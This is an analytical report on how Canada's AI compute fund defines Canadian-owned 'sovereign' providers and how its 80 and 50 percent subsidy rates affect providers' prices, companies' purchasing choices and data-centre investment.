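In the first phase, a provider counted as Canadian if it was incorporated in Canada and ran its service entirely from data centres there. ISED explicitly accepted multinationals with a Canadian entity, as long as the infrastructure and data stayed in the country. Nationality mattered only for providers based in countries under Canadian sanctions or in places that raised national security concerns, and companies could not claim for those.

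| Where a company rents compute | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian-owned provider, data centre in Canada | Up to two-thirds | Up to 80% |
| Foreign company's Canadian subsidiary, data centre in Canada | Up to two-thirds | Up to 50% |
| Data centre outside Canada | Up to half, until 31 March 2027 | Probably nothing |

The new terms reduce funding for customers of American clouds' Canadian data centres. If the Halifax heart-scan company spent its $1.2 million at Amazon's data centres in Montreal, it could receive $600,000, down from $800,000 under the old terms. Canadian-owned and American-owned data centres in the same city used to qualify for the same rate, but their rates now differ by 30 percentage points.

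The government had already written in its June strategy that sovereign infrastructure should operate under Canadian control and Canadian law, as McIntyre notes. Putting servers in Canada doesn't by itself provide that control. Amazon's servers in Montreal bring some jobs to Quebec, but executives in Seattle can still decide what to charge for using them, which chips to install and whether to expand.

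### The four tests

In *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), University of Ottawa law professor Michael Geist quotes the definition from ISED's updated program guide. A provider must be incorporated in Canada, have "ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority", run its computing infrastructure in Canada, and process and store data there.

Incorporation is the easiest test to meet. Any foreign company can set up a Canadian subsidiary, and the large American cloud providers did so long ago, so the test excludes only providers that sell into Canada from abroad.

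Whether a provider qualifies depends mostly on who owns it. The word "ultimate" suggests that ISED will look past holding companies to the owner at the top, so an American firm could not qualify by placing a Canadian company between itself and its Canadian subsidiary. But the wording that Geist quotes contains no percentage and does not distinguish between shares and votes. Both omissions can matter for a young cloud company that has raised money abroad.

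Suppose a provider has its head office in Toronto. Its Canadian founders own 30 percent of the shares, a Canadian pension fund owns 15 percent, and two unrelated American funds own 35 and 20 percent. The founders' shares carry two votes each and all the others carry one, so Canadians own 45 percent of the company but hold about 58 percent of the votes.

| Possible reading of "Canadian ownership" | Does the provider pass? |
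|---|---|
| Canadians own most of the shares | No |
| Canadians hold most of the votes | Yes |
| Canadians hold at least two-thirds of the votes | No |
| No foreign company owns a majority | Yes |

For a customer with a $5 million project, the choice of reading is worth up to $1.5 million.

ISED had many existing tests to choose from. Canadian Shield Institute's *Canadian Dupes* (2026) points to those for telecom companies, broadcasters, airlines and food labels. The two-thirds reading comes from the telecom rules for a carrier's parent company. For the carrier itself, Canadians must own at least 80 percent of the voting shares and hold at least 80 percent of the board seats.

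Decision-making authority is even harder to define. McIntyre describes the requirement as Canadian ownership and operation, with governance and decision-making authority in Canada. Geist notes that the standards for such authority "remain undefined". ISED could look at where the board meets, where the chief executive lives, or who can shut down a customer's service. A foreign investor with a minority stake often has a veto over a sale of the company or a large new debt. Such vetoes are common in venture capital and rarely affect daily operations, but a strict official could treat them as foreign authority over important decisions.

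The infrastructure test resembles the one in the first phase, but it could cause difficulty for Canadian providers that also have data centres abroad. In the first phase, ISED reimbursed each cost according to where the company incurred it, so work done in Canada got the Canadian rate even if the provider had servers elsewhere. Keeping that approach would make sense, because otherwise a Canadian provider could lose its status by opening a data centre in Sweden, even if its Canadian customers never used it.

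The data test applies to both processing and storage, so a provider that trained a model in Quebec but kept the backup copies in Ohio would presumably fail. Geist's main criticism of the definition concerns a separate question, whether Canadian ownership and storage keep data beyond the reach of foreign courts.

ISED applies none of the four tests to the chips or the software. Sovereign providers can fill their data centres with American Nvidia GPUs, and almost all will, since Canada has no comparable supplier. Geist calls reliance on foreign chips, software and models "largely unavoidable".

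### Does the fund still pay for compute outside Canada?

Canadian subsidiaries of foreign companies almost certainly don't qualify for the 80 percent rate, although accounts of the new terms differ slightly. McIntyre and Geist both say the lower rate is for these subsidiaries. Faisal says it is for other eligible providers based in Canada, and Riehl says it covers cloud-based AI compute in general.

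ISED was already phasing out support for foreign computing, and under the first-phase rules that support ends on 31 March 2027. Health applicants can expect a decision around then at the earliest, so the old rule would hardly help them even if it carried over.

One loophole may remain. Canadian customers of Amazon's cloud normally sign with its Canadian subsidiary but can run their work in many countries, so the Halifax company could buy from that subsidiary and train its model in Virginia. The first phase dealt with this by paying according to where the computing took place. If ISED looked only at who issued the invoice in the second phase, the company could claim 50 percent for the work done in Virginia. That would defeat much of the purpose of the new terms, so it would be risky for applicants to count on it.

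There may also be a gap for Canadian-owned providers that fail one of the tests, for example because they store backups abroad. These providers are neither sovereign nor subsidiaries of foreign companies. Their customers would get 50 percent under Faisal's description, but might get nothing on a literal reading of McIntyre's.

### Applying the tests to real providers

The ratings in this table are estimates based on the published tests, since only ISED can decide whether a provider qualifies.

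| Provider | Likely rate | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Telus, Bell | 80% | Telecom law already limits foreign ownership |
| Buzz HPC | Uncertain | Its parent company moved its head office to Texas |
| Cohere | Uncertain | Foreign investors, and who runs the data centre |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google data centres in Canada | 50% | American parent companies |
| OVHcloud in Beauharnois, Quebec | 50% | French parent company |
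| A Canadian reseller of a foreign cloud | Uncertain | Whether it must operate the infrastructure itself |

Telus and Bell are the safest choices for the 80 percent rate. Both trade on the Toronto and New York stock exchanges and have many foreign shareholders, but telecom law limits how many votes those shareholders can hold. ISED would undermine its own programme by setting a Canadian-ownership threshold that excluded Canada's largest telecom companies.

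Bell's customers may still need to check who owns the machines they use. In June 2026 Bell announced a partnership with the language model developer Cohere, the server manufacturer Hypertec, and Buzz HPC, which rents out AI chips. According to Telecompaper's *Bell, Cohere, Hypertec, Buzz HPC partner to boost sovereign AI*, Bell provides data centres and network connections, and Buzz HPC provides the computing infrastructure, using hardware that Hypertec makes in Canada. If Bell bills the customer but Buzz HPC owns the chips, ISED may have to decide which of them is the provider.

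Digital Journal's *Bell, Cohere, and partners announce sovereign AI deal* (2026) describes all four partners as Canadian, but Buzz HPC is a difficult case. Around the start of 2025, its parent, the bitcoin-mining company HIVE Digital Technologies, announced it was moving its head office from Vancouver to San Antonio, Texas. If HIVE's executives still run the group from there, Buzz HPC could meet the criteria for incorporation, infrastructure and data but fail the one for decision-making. Its managers in Canada might answer that they make the decisions that matter to customers. Ownership is also uncertain, because HIVE's shares trade every day on Nasdaq as well as the TSX Venture Exchange.

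Whether Cohere counts as Canadian-owned depends on how ISED measures ownership. Cohere has its head office in Toronto and is the government's favourite example of a Canadian AI company. The Logic has reported that Ottawa will invest up to $1.6 billion in it, but its investors also include Nvidia and other American companies. Cohere mainly sells access to models. A company that used one in its product might be able to claim the cost as AI processing, if ISED accepts Cohere as a compute provider. ISED would then have to consider whose data centre ran the model. In 2024, Cohere arranged to use a new data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, that the American company CoreWeave would operate.

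Foreign-owned clouds do not qualify for the 80 percent rate. refdesk.ca's *Ottawa Awards $66M to 44 AI Companies*, a guide for founders written under the first-phase rules, suggests Telus, OVHcloud and the Canadian regions of Amazon, Microsoft and Google as Canadian compute providers. That advice was reasonable then, but a founder who followed it now could get 50 percent instead of 80. The ownership test excludes companies from every foreign country, including OVHcloud, which is based in France, an ally whose government shares Canada's worries about American technology.

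Resellers could become the most contentious group. A Canadian-owned company could, for example, buy Amazon capacity in Montreal, add 10 percent to the price and resell it under its own name. If the Halifax company bought directly from Amazon, it would pay $600,000 of its $1.2 million bill. Through the reseller, the bill would be $1.32 million, but the company would pay only $264,000 if the reseller counted as sovereign. ISED would pay $1.056 million instead of $600,000, and most of the money would still go to Amazon.

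A sovereign provider must operate its compute infrastructure in Canada, which should exclude pure resellers. It is less clear how ISED would treat a Canadian cloud that owns its chips but keeps them in an American company's building, or one that owns the building and leases the chips. Such arrangements are common in the industry, and a rule that excluded all of them might leave few qualifying providers. ISED will probably have to accept some foreign involvement and decide how much.

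### Who has to prove that a provider qualifies?

In the first phase, ISED set criteria for providers and required subsidized companies that used a domestic provider to supply documents showing that it met the criteria. ISED does not appear to have published a list of approved providers for the second phase.

This worked reasonably well when the criteria were about location, because a provider can easily show where its data centre is. Ownership is harder for a customer to document. A private cloud company may not want to reveal its investors to a 40-person start-up, and even if it does, the start-up has no special expertise to judge whether the shareholders' agreement gives too much power to a foreign fund. Dozens of applicants might have to investigate the same provider, and they could reach different conclusions.

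ISED could avoid this by assessing each provider once and publishing the results. That would especially help applicants to the health call, who may need a compute contract before they know which rate applies. Without a published list, an applicant could ask the provider for a written guarantee that it meets the four tests, with a price reduction if ISED disagrees.

Ownership can also change during a project. If an American company bought the Halifax company's provider halfway through the year, the remaining $600,000 of compute might qualify for 50 percent instead of 80, which would cost the Halifax company $180,000. Larger firms often buy successful start-ups, and many of the likely buyers are American. ISED could protect recipients by fixing the rate when they sign their contribution agreements, though in such cases it would then pay the 80 percent rate for compute from a foreign-owned provider.

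### A different rule for the supercomputer

ISED defines sovereignty differently for the public supercomputer it is planning, even though both programmes belong to the same compute strategy. The AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (SCIP) offers about $890 million over seven years to build and run the machine. In the program's guide, ISED requires the core infrastructure to be "owned or contractually controlled by Canadian entities". Applicants can lease equipment if they show how they will meet the sovereignty requirements.

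A Canadian university might therefore satisfy SCIP by leasing a supercomputer from an American company, if the contract gives the university control over who uses it and prevents the supplier from switching it off. If the same American company sold time on an identical machine to the Halifax company, the fund would pay only 50 percent.

The law firm Torys also sees room for foreign participation. According to Torys' *Canada launches Artificial Intelligence Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026), applicants to the program need safeguards that limit a foreign party's power to restrict access, a weaker condition than a ban on foreign involvement. They must also "prioritize" keeping data in Canada, whereas a sovereign provider under the fund must process and store it there.

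But SCIP is stricter about who is in charge. Only non-profit organisations and post-secondary institutions incorporated in Canada can lead an application, and companies can join only as partners. Canadian institutions must decide which components go into the system, who can use it and for what purposes. They also need enough technical staff and enough access to suppliers' proprietary code to review software changes and detect risks. ISED could use these conditions to explain what "decision-making authority" means for the fund. At present, a Canadian-owned cloud that left all its technical decisions to a foreign contractor might still pass.

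Some of the difference makes sense. SCIP will support one very large system, so ISED can study its contracts in detail and negotiate changes. The fund may have to deal with hundreds of cloud contracts, many worth less than $1 million, and a simple ownership test would take less work to apply. But the test won't be simple until ISED says how much Canadian ownership is enough.

### Reactions to the definition

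The Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank that works on economic sovereignty, had been asking for such a definition. Its *Budget 2026 says “sovereign” 114 times*, published on 13 November 2026, criticized the government for using the word throughout the budget without explaining what a Canadian company was. After ISED published the fund's new rules less than two weeks later, Vass Bednar, the institute's managing director, told McIntyre, "It's the clearest definition we've seen."

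The institute uses a somewhat different definition, counting a company as Canadian if it has its headquarters in Canada and no foreign parent or government has majority control. Tenstorrent, an AI chip designer that started in Toronto and is lobbying Ottawa for support, fails this test because it moved its headquarters to Silicon Valley. The institute thinks it would meet the control requirement, since it doesn't seem to have a foreign majority owner. ISED's wording may be stricter about control, because a company owned by a hundred American investors has no foreign parent, but it would be odd to call its ownership Canadian.

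The institute also wants the government to apply similar criteria to federal contracts in general, so that public money does not go to foreign firms. The government's Buy Canadian policy took effect in December 2025. Dan Mazier, an opposition Conservative MP, complained to Gillingham, in *Buy Canadian Restrictions Loose*, that any company with an address in Canada counts as Canadian under the policy. In a recent example, the Commissionaires, a Canadian organisation that employs veterans, lost a federal security contract to an American company's Canadian subsidiary. MPs defeated a Conservative motion to cancel the contract in early November 2026, as Griffin (2026) reported in *Canadian veteran group loses federal security contracts to subsidiary of American company*. Under an ownership test like the fund's, the subsidiary would not have counted as Canadian.

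Cloud providers and AI companies appear to have said little in public about the definition in its first days. Nichols reported on 9 November that Canadian technology companies saw promise in the budget's plan for 500 megawatts of sovereign compute, but those companies had not yet seen ISED's rules. The rules give Telus and Bell an advantage over American competitors, while an AI company that has built its product on Amazon's tools has to weigh the higher rate against the work of moving to a qualifying provider.

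ISED spokesperson Leela Polushin told McIntyre that the definition applies strictly to the fund's new subsidy, although the principle of Canadian control over critical capabilities and decisions is "consistent". Investors planning a data centre therefore cannot assume that a provider that qualifies for the 80 percent rate will also count as sovereign when it seeks federal contracts or construction funding.

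## How much does the 80 percent rate change what companies buy?

The 80 percent rate can make a Canadian-owned provider the cheaper choice even when its prices are much higher. If a project stays under the fund's spending limit and gets a grant, the Canadian-owned provider can charge up to two and a half times as much as a foreign-owned Canadian provider before the company pays more by choosing it. The advantage is smaller for large projects and for repayable support. Discounts from the big American clouds and the cost of moving software can eliminate it.

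### The company's price after the subsidy

If a provider charges a price *p* and the fund pays a share *s* of it, the company pays (1 − *s*) × *p*. If a foreign-owned Canadian provider rents out a GPU for $4 an hour, the company pays $2 an hour at the 50 percent rate. At the 80 percent rate, a sovereign provider charging the same price would cost the company 80 cents an hour, and one charging $10 would cost it $2.

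A company pays 20 percent of a sovereign provider's price and 50 percent of a foreign-owned provider's, so it pays the same amount when the sovereign price is 2.5 times as high, whatever the starting price. The Halifax heart-scan company would pay $600,000 on a $1.2 million bill from a foreign-owned provider and the same on a $3 million bill from a sovereign one, while ISED's share would rise from $600,000 to $2.4 million.

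In the first phase this ratio was 1, because purchases from both kinds of provider were subsidised at the same rate, so a Canadian-owned provider had to match its foreign-owned competitors' prices. The old rates gave it an advantage only over data centres abroad. It could charge up to 1.5 times their prices without costing the buyer more.

The higher rate also gives companies less reason to bargain. If the Halifax company talks a sovereign provider down by $100,000, it saves $20,000 and ISED saves the other $80,000. If a province covers the rest of the bill, the company saves nothing.

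These figures assume the company keeps the money. A repayable contribution is worth much less, because the company gains only from paying later. If each dollar of support is worth *v* dollars to the company, the highest price ratio becomes (1 − 0.5*v*) ÷ (1 − 0.8*v*).

| Type of support | Value of each $1 to the company | Most a sovereign provider can charge |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $1.00 | 2.5 times the foreign-owned provider's price |
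| Conditionally repayable, with half likely to be waived | About $0.50 | 1.25 times |
| Loan that saves the company some interest | About $0.20 | 1.07 times |

A company that expects a loan therefore has little reason to pay a sovereign provider more than a few percent extra. In the first phase, ISED chose the form of support while assessing applications, and applicants might already have signed a compute contract by then. If it does the same for the health call, some companies will have to choose a provider without knowing whether the ratio is 2.5 or close to 1.

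The chance of rejection has a similar effect. If a company has even odds of winning a grant and must honour its contract either way, it should value each dollar of the possible grant at about 50 cents. It could then justify paying a sovereign provider 1.25 times as much, unless it can make the contract conditional on the award.

### The $5 million ceiling

The fund limits eligible costs to $5 million, and a company whose project costs more pays the excess itself.

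The ceiling does not change the break-even price for a job that costs $2 million at a foreign-owned provider. The fund pays $1 million and the company pays $1 million. If a sovereign provider charges $5 million for the same job, the fund pays 80 percent, or $4 million, and the company again pays $1 million. The sovereign provider can therefore charge up to 2.5 times as much without the company paying more.

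For a job that costs $5 million at the foreign-owned provider, a sovereign provider can charge a much smaller premium before the company pays more. The company pays $2.5 million at the foreign-owned provider. The fund can contribute at most $4 million at a sovereign provider, so the company's share there reaches $2.5 million when the total bill is $6.5 million, or 1.3 times the foreign-owned provider's price.

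| Cost at foreign-owned provider | Company pays there | Sovereign bill at which it pays the same | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $500,000 | $2.5 million | 2.5 |
| $2 million | $1 million | $5 million | 2.5 |
| $3 million | $1.5 million | $5.5 million | 1.83 |
| $5 million | $2.5 million | $6.5 million | 1.3 |
| $10 million | $7.5 million | $11.5 million | 1.15 |

For computing jobs of $5 million or more, choosing a sovereign provider adds at most $1.5 million in subsidy. The companies with the biggest computing needs therefore get the weakest incentive relative to their spending, even though they could do the most to fill a new Canadian data centre.

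Splitting the work between two providers can restore some of the incentive to use a sovereign one. If a sovereign provider charges twice as much for the $3 million job, moving the whole job would cost $6 million, and the company would pay $2 million of that, compared with $1.5 million if it stayed with the foreign-owned provider. But the company could move two-thirds of the work for $4 million and leave the rest at the foreign-owned provider for $1 million. The bills would total exactly $5 million, of which the company would pay $800,000 plus $500,000, or $1.3 million.

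The company saves $200,000 this way, while the government's cost rises from $1.5 million to $3.7 million. If ISED still reimburses each part at its own rate, as it did in the first phase, applicants with large bills should work out the price of splitting their compute between providers before they commit to one.

### How much computing the public money supports

A federal dollar supports $1.25 of compute purchases at the 80 percent rate and $2 at 50 percent. It supported $1.50 at the old two-thirds rate.

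These sums measure spending, and a dollar buys less computing at an expensive provider. The next table shows what happens as the sovereign provider's price rises for a job that costs $1 million at a foreign-owned provider. The last column values the work at the foreign-owned provider's prices and assumes that every company makes the same choice.

| Provider | Company pays | ISED pays | Computing that $700 million supports |
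|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-owned | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1.4 billion |
| Sovereign, same price | $200,000 | $800,000 | $875 million |
| Sovereign, 1.25 times the price | $250,000 | $1 million | $700 million |
| Sovereign, 1.5 times the price | $300,000 | $1.2 million | $583 million |
| Sovereign, 2.5 times the price | $500,000 | $2 million | $350 million |

If a sovereign provider charges more than 1.25 times what a foreign-owned provider would, ISED's share alone exceeds the foreign-owned provider's full price. The company still has good reason to choose the sovereign provider, because the company itself pays less there.

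A modest premium may be worth paying to build a domestic industry, but at the top of the range the government would get only a quarter of the computing it could have bought through foreign-owned providers. ISED could limit the premium by capping the hourly price it reimburses for each type of chip, or by asking applicants for a competing quote.

### What a price list leaves out

The published hourly price of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, is a poor guide to what a company will pay, and it can change suddenly. In June 2025 Amazon cut its on-demand price for machines with H100s by 44 percent. A sovereign provider that had charged 1.5 times Amazon's old price would then have been charging nearly 2.7 times the new one, too large a difference for even the 80 percent rate to offset.

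Few large customers pay the on-demand price. Cloud providers give discounts to companies that commit to spending a certain amount or reserve chips for a year or more. They also give start-ups free credits, and Google has offered AI start-ups up to US$350,000 in credits. In the first phase, a company could claim only costs it had paid, so using credits would reduce its subsidy as well as its bill.

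Moving to another provider is expensive too. A company that has built its product on Amazon's database, security and monitoring services can't simply copy it to a provider that rents out bare machines. Its engineers have to replace those services or learn to run them. The first-phase rules did not cover the engineers' salaries or the fees for moving data. Every dollar of unsubsidized switching costs lowers the highest sovereign bill worth accepting by five dollars, because the company pays only a fifth of that bill.

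Suppose the Halifax company already uses a foreign-owned provider, where its $1.2 million of compute comes with a 25 percent discount and $200,000 in credits. Moving to a Canadian-owned provider would cost $150,000 in engineering time.

| What the company takes into account | Its cost if it stays | Highest sovereign bill worth accepting | Compared with the $1.2 million list price |
|---|---|---|---|
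| List price only | $600,000 | $3 million | 2.5 times |
| Plus the 25 percent discount | $450,000 | $2.25 million | 1.88 times |
| Plus $200,000 in credits | $350,000 | $1.75 million | 1.46 times |
| Plus $150,000 to move | $350,000 | $1 million | 0.83 times |

After all three adjustments, the sovereign provider has to charge less than its competitor's list price to win the business. It could also offer discounts and credits, or help with the move. A company starting a new project, but otherwise in the same situation, has little or nothing to move and could accept a bill of up to $1.75 million, so the 80 percent rate will probably influence new projects more than existing ones.

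The same chip can also deliver different amounts of work at different providers. Training a large model requires hundreds of chips to exchange data constantly, so a slow network leaves some of them idle, and a crash can waste hours of computing. If a job takes 20 percent longer at the sovereign provider, the highest hourly price that provider can charge falls from 2.5 times its competitor's to about 2.1 times. For a company that serves hospitals around the clock, an outage might cost more than any saving on compute.

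Price lists also don't show what a company would pay after the subsidy ends. Running a model might cost a company $100,000 a month at a foreign-owned provider and $150,000 at a sovereign one. With the subsidy, it would pay $50,000 or $30,000, so choosing the sovereign provider would save it $20,000 a month, or $480,000 over two years. Without the subsidy, the sovereign provider would cost $50,000 a month more, and a company that stayed would lose the whole saving in less than ten months.

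A one-off training run avoids this problem because the company can finish it before the funding stops, but inference continues for as long as customers use the product. If sovereign providers remain more expensive, companies may use them for subsidized training and run inference somewhere cheaper. The fund would then give Canadian providers temporary business without the steady customers that would help them pay for a data centre.

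### Who gains when providers are nearly full?

If companies suddenly want more sovereign compute and providers have few free chips, providers can raise their prices and keep much of the subsidy meant for their customers. Nichols described smaller AI start-ups being crowded out of the race for compute, so this is a realistic concern.

Two elasticities determine how providers and customers split the gain. The elasticity of supply, *S*, is the percentage by which providers increase the amount they offer when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of demand, *D*, is the percentage by which customers increase their purchases when the price they pay falls by 1 percent. For a small subsidy, the providers' share of the gain is *D* ÷ (*S* + *D*).

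Suppose *D* is 1. If providers can hardly expand, so *S* is 0.25, they get 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80 percent, of the gain. If they can easily add chips, so *S* is 4, they get 20 percent.

The next table applies these elasticities to the larger change from the two-thirds rate to 80 percent. It starts with a sovereign GPU that costs $3 an hour, of which the customer paid $1, and assumes that both elasticities stay constant as prices change.

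| Situation | New hourly price | Subsidized customer pays | ISED pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $3.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Supply hard to expand, all customers subsidized | $4.51 | $0.90 | $3.61 |
| Supply easy to expand, all customers subsidized | $3.32 | $0.66 | $2.66 |
| Supply hard to expand, 10 percent of demand subsidized | $3.16 | $0.63 | $2.53 |

In the second row, ISED pays $1.61 more per hour and the customer saves 10 cents. The provider gets the other $1.51. Customers use only about 11 percent more computing, because little more is available to buy.

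The last row is probably more realistic for a provider that also serves banks, governments and large companies. The subsidized customers keep most of the benefit because their extra demand raises the price only slightly. But the other customers pay 16 cents more per hour and get nothing from the fund. They could include start-ups that were too young to apply or that ISED turned down.

At about $210 million a year, the second phase would support roughly $260 million of annual purchases at the 80 percent rate. That is too small compared with the world market for AI chips to affect what Nvidia charges. But it could push up prices at Canadian-owned providers, which have far less capacity than the large American ones and can't add a data centre in a few months.

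Research on other subsidies suggests that both outcomes are possible. *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods* (Goolsbee, 1998) estimated that a 10 percent tax credit for business investment in the United States raised equipment prices by 3.5 to 7 percent. *Are Investment Incentives Blunted by Changes in Prices of Capital Goods?* (Hassett and Hubbard, 1998) concluded that most countries can buy more equipment without raising its price much, because they buy on a world market. Canadian providers buy their chips on a world market too, but they also need buildings, electricity and staff in Canada, which take longer to find.

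Competition from foreign-owned providers limits how far sovereign providers can raise prices. Customers have no financial reason to stay with a sovereign provider once it charges 2.5 times as much as a foreign-owned one, and most lose that reason at a lower price. Higher profits could be useful if providers spend them on new capacity. The government would then be paying for expansion through customers' bills, without any commitment from providers to build.

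### How much would companies have bought anyway?

Companies would have bought some of the subsidized computing without the fund. If the Halifax company had planned to spend $720,000 and the subsidy leads it to spend $1.2 million, the fund adds $480,000 of computing. At the 80 percent rate, the subsidy costs ISED $960,000, so each public dollar adds 50 cents of computing. At 50 percent, the same increase would cost ISED $600,000, and each dollar would add 80 cents.

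The fund adds at least as much compute spending as it costs only if the company had planned to spend no more than its own share of the subsidized bill. At the 80 percent rate, that share is $240,000 of the $1.2 million, so the subsidy would have to make the company buy at least five times as much compute as it otherwise would. At 50 percent, the company would have to buy at least twice as much.

Studies of similar programmes find that small firms respond more than large ones. Bronzini and Iachini (2014), in *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?*, examined a programme in northern Italy that scored firms' research proposals and funded those above a cut-off. They compared firms just above the cut-off with those just below it, which were likely to be similar in other ways. Small firms increased their investment by about the amount of the subsidy, while larger firms did not increase theirs.

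In *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, Criscuolo, Martin, Overman and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern for British investment subsidies. The subsidies raised employment at small firms, but large firms took the money without expanding.

The closest Canadian evidence comes from a tax credit for research. *Tax Credits and Small Firm R&D Spending* (Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe, 2020) examines a 2004 change that gave more small firms access to a generous rate. Eligible firms increased their research spending by 17 percent. The effect was larger for firms that owed no tax and so received the credit as a cash refund, and spending on outside contractors responded more than spending on wages. Both results are encouraging for the fund, since many start-ups make no profit and renting more compute is as easy as hiring a contractor.

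Two differences could make the fund less effective than these programmes. Its 500-employee limit admits companies much larger than a typical start-up, and ISED's checks on applicants' finances favour those most able to pay for compute themselves, whereas a tax credit goes to every firm that meets the rules.

Even a company that buys no extra compute may switch to a Canadian-owned provider, which is one of the government's aims. To see what that might cost, suppose 100 companies each spend $1 million on compute and every provider charges the same price. Suppose also that 40 would choose a Canadian-owned provider if the fund paid 50 percent everywhere, and that 70 would with the 80 percent rate.

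The higher rate costs the government $300,000 more for each of the 70 companies, or $21 million. Of this, $12 million goes to the 40 companies that would have chosen a sovereign provider anyway. The other 30 move $30 million of business to Canadian-owned providers, so the government pays 70 cents extra for each dollar it redirects. If only 10 companies switched, it would pay $1.50 extra for each dollar redirected.

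ISED could estimate the rate's effect by asking applicants to the health call which provider they use now and what they would buy without the subsidy. Companies have a reason to exaggerate the fund's influence, so ISED could also follow applicants that narrowly missed out, as Bronzini and Iachini did in Italy. ISED said it would formally document every assessment in the first phase. If those records include scores, it could already compare the 89 funded companies with the strongest applicants it rejected.

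## Is there enough Canadian-owned compute to buy?

The fund's recipients would need only a small part of Canada's AI computing capacity, but they may struggle to find it at Canadian-owned providers. At the 80 percent rate, the second phase could support $875 million of purchases, enough to pay for roughly 10 to 30 megawatts of data centre capacity for three years. Canada has about 300 megawatts. But at least one Canadian-owned site has sold out, and Bell is leasing a large new data centre in Saskatchewan to two American companies.

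### What 300 megawatts means

Data centre companies measure a site's capacity by how much electricity it can use at one time, in megawatts (MW), because power is often the hardest thing to expand. An owner can replace old chips within months, while a bigger grid connection can take years.

An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. With its share of the power for the server, network and cooling, it needs about 1.6 kilowatts, so one megawatt runs roughly 600 of them. Newer chips do more work but draw more power, so a megawatt runs fewer. A start-up that rents 300 H100s for six weeks uses about half a megawatt during that time. At the same rate, 300 megawatts could run about 180,000 H100s.

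The 300 MW estimate comes from *Data Centres Are the New Critical Infrastructure* (Shandal, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a Boston Consulting Group paper. The estimate covers data centres for AI rather than ordinary cloud computing. According to one of the paper's charts, the figure is for 2025, so it probably leaves out sites that opened in 2026.

The paper does not report how much of the capacity is Canadian-owned or how much is for rent. Some of it may belong to companies that use all their chips themselves, and some to American clouds whose customers can get only the 50 percent rate. If the fund's recipients need 18 MW, a middle estimate, about one-sixteenth of the capacity would have to be Canadian-owned, unsold and open to small customers.

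Shandal and colleagues expect Canadian users to need about 1.3 gigawatts (GW) by 2030. They count 3.5 to 4 GW in announced projects, which would easily cover that need if Canadians owned and governed the sites. Their analysis calls for some caution because one co-author runs the electricity producer Capital Power and another founded a private equity firm. Companies also announce data centres long before they have the power, customers or loans they need to build them.

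### Why small companies lose out

Ali Asaria of Transformer Lab, which makes tools for training AI models, told Josh Scott of BetaKit in November 2026 that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price." Telus's data centre in Rimouski, Quebec, was "completely sold out" by May, according to the Government of Canada (2026). One founder's experience and one full data centre fit Scott's report that builders can currently choose among buyers, but they don't prove a national shortage.

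Builders choose large buyers mainly because of how they borrow. Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, puts the cost of a data centre at about $10 million per megawatt for the building and more than $30 million per megawatt for the computing equipment, according to Torys (2026). A 20 MW site would therefore cost about $800 million. Few builders have that much cash, and a bank will want to know who is going to pay for the computing before it lends them the rest, so builders have to sell capacity before it exists.

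A large foreign technology company can sign a five-year contract for all 20 MW, and the bank only has to check one credit rating. If chips rent for $3 an hour each, filling the same site would take about 260 customers the size of the Halifax heart-scan company, each spending $1.2 million a year. Many of them would not know how much compute they would need in three years, or whether they would still be in business.

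The start-ups are stuck too, because they need compute to build the products that would make them creditworthy. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister who helped design the 2024 compute strategy, described this to Scott as a "chicken-and-egg, Catch-22 problem".

Large customers can also help pay for construction directly. Bell expects to spend about $1.7 billion on its new data centre near Regina, and customers' prepayments and setup fees will offset $400 million of that, according to iPhone in Canada's *Bell to Build $1.7 Billion AI Data Centre in Saskatchewan* (2026). A start-up that waits months for ISED to reimburse it can't offer similar upfront payments.

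### How much capacity could the fund keep busy?

The next table converts $875 million of purchases into chips and megawatts. It assumes that ISED spends the whole $700 million at the 80 percent rate, and that recipients spread their purchases evenly over three years and buy only H100 rentals that run around the clock. One megawatt powers 600 chips.

| Price per chip per hour | Chips in use | Capacity |
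|---|---|---|
| $2 | 16,600 | 28 MW |
| $3 | 11,100 | 18 MW |
| $4 | 8,300 | 14 MW |
| $6 | 5,500 | 9 MW |

Brookfield's cost figures lead to a similar result. At $40 million per megawatt, $875 million would build and equip about 22 MW outright, or about 16 MW if Brookfield's figures are in US dollars.

The real number could well be lower. Some of the money will go to storage and software licences, and some recipients will choose foreign-owned providers. Companies would also have bought some of this computing without a subsidy, so the new demand is smaller than the total.

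The fund's recipients would use 18 MW, equal to about 6 percent of Canada's current capacity or 1.5 percent of the 1.2 GW site that Bell plans in Saskatchewan.

### Can subsidised customers get a data centre built?

Solomon argues that the fund creates demand, which then supports investment in Canadian-owned infrastructure. This argument works best for a provider that already has a building with spare power and only needs to fill it with chips. At $3 an hour each, a megawatt of H100s brings in about $16 million a year. A three-year contract would bring in $47 million, which could cover the $30 million of equipment as well as electricity, staff and interest. A one-year contract would cover only about half the cost of the equipment, so the provider would have to bet on finding another customer.

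A new building is much harder to finance this way. It might take 20 years to pay off, but first-phase projects could last no more than three years, and the second phase ends in March 2030. The subsidy is also weak security for a bank. ISED reimburses the start-up after it has paid the provider, so if the start-up fails partway through a project, the subsidy stops and the provider is left with idle machines. Because ISED awards the money through a competition, a provider also can't know in advance which of its customers will get it.

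A more basic problem with the argument is that if providers are already turning customers away, more demand will mostly push up prices. Providers lack power, chips, and customers that a bank will trust to keep paying for five or ten years. The fund does make start-ups better able to pay, which should help them compete for space. It will probably lead some Canadian-owned providers to add chips to existing buildings, but it is unlikely to determine whether anyone builds a 100 MW data centre.

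ISED could get more built with the same money by letting recipients combine their orders into one long-term contract, or by paying its share directly to the provider.

### The 500-megawatt pledge

In the budget of 5 November 2026, the government promised to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 MW of sovereign compute, using "backstops and offtake agreements" to attract private money. The plan would address the financing problem much more directly than the fund does. At 600 chips per megawatt, 500 MW could run 300,000 H100s, about 27 times as many as the fund would keep in use at $3 per chip-hour.

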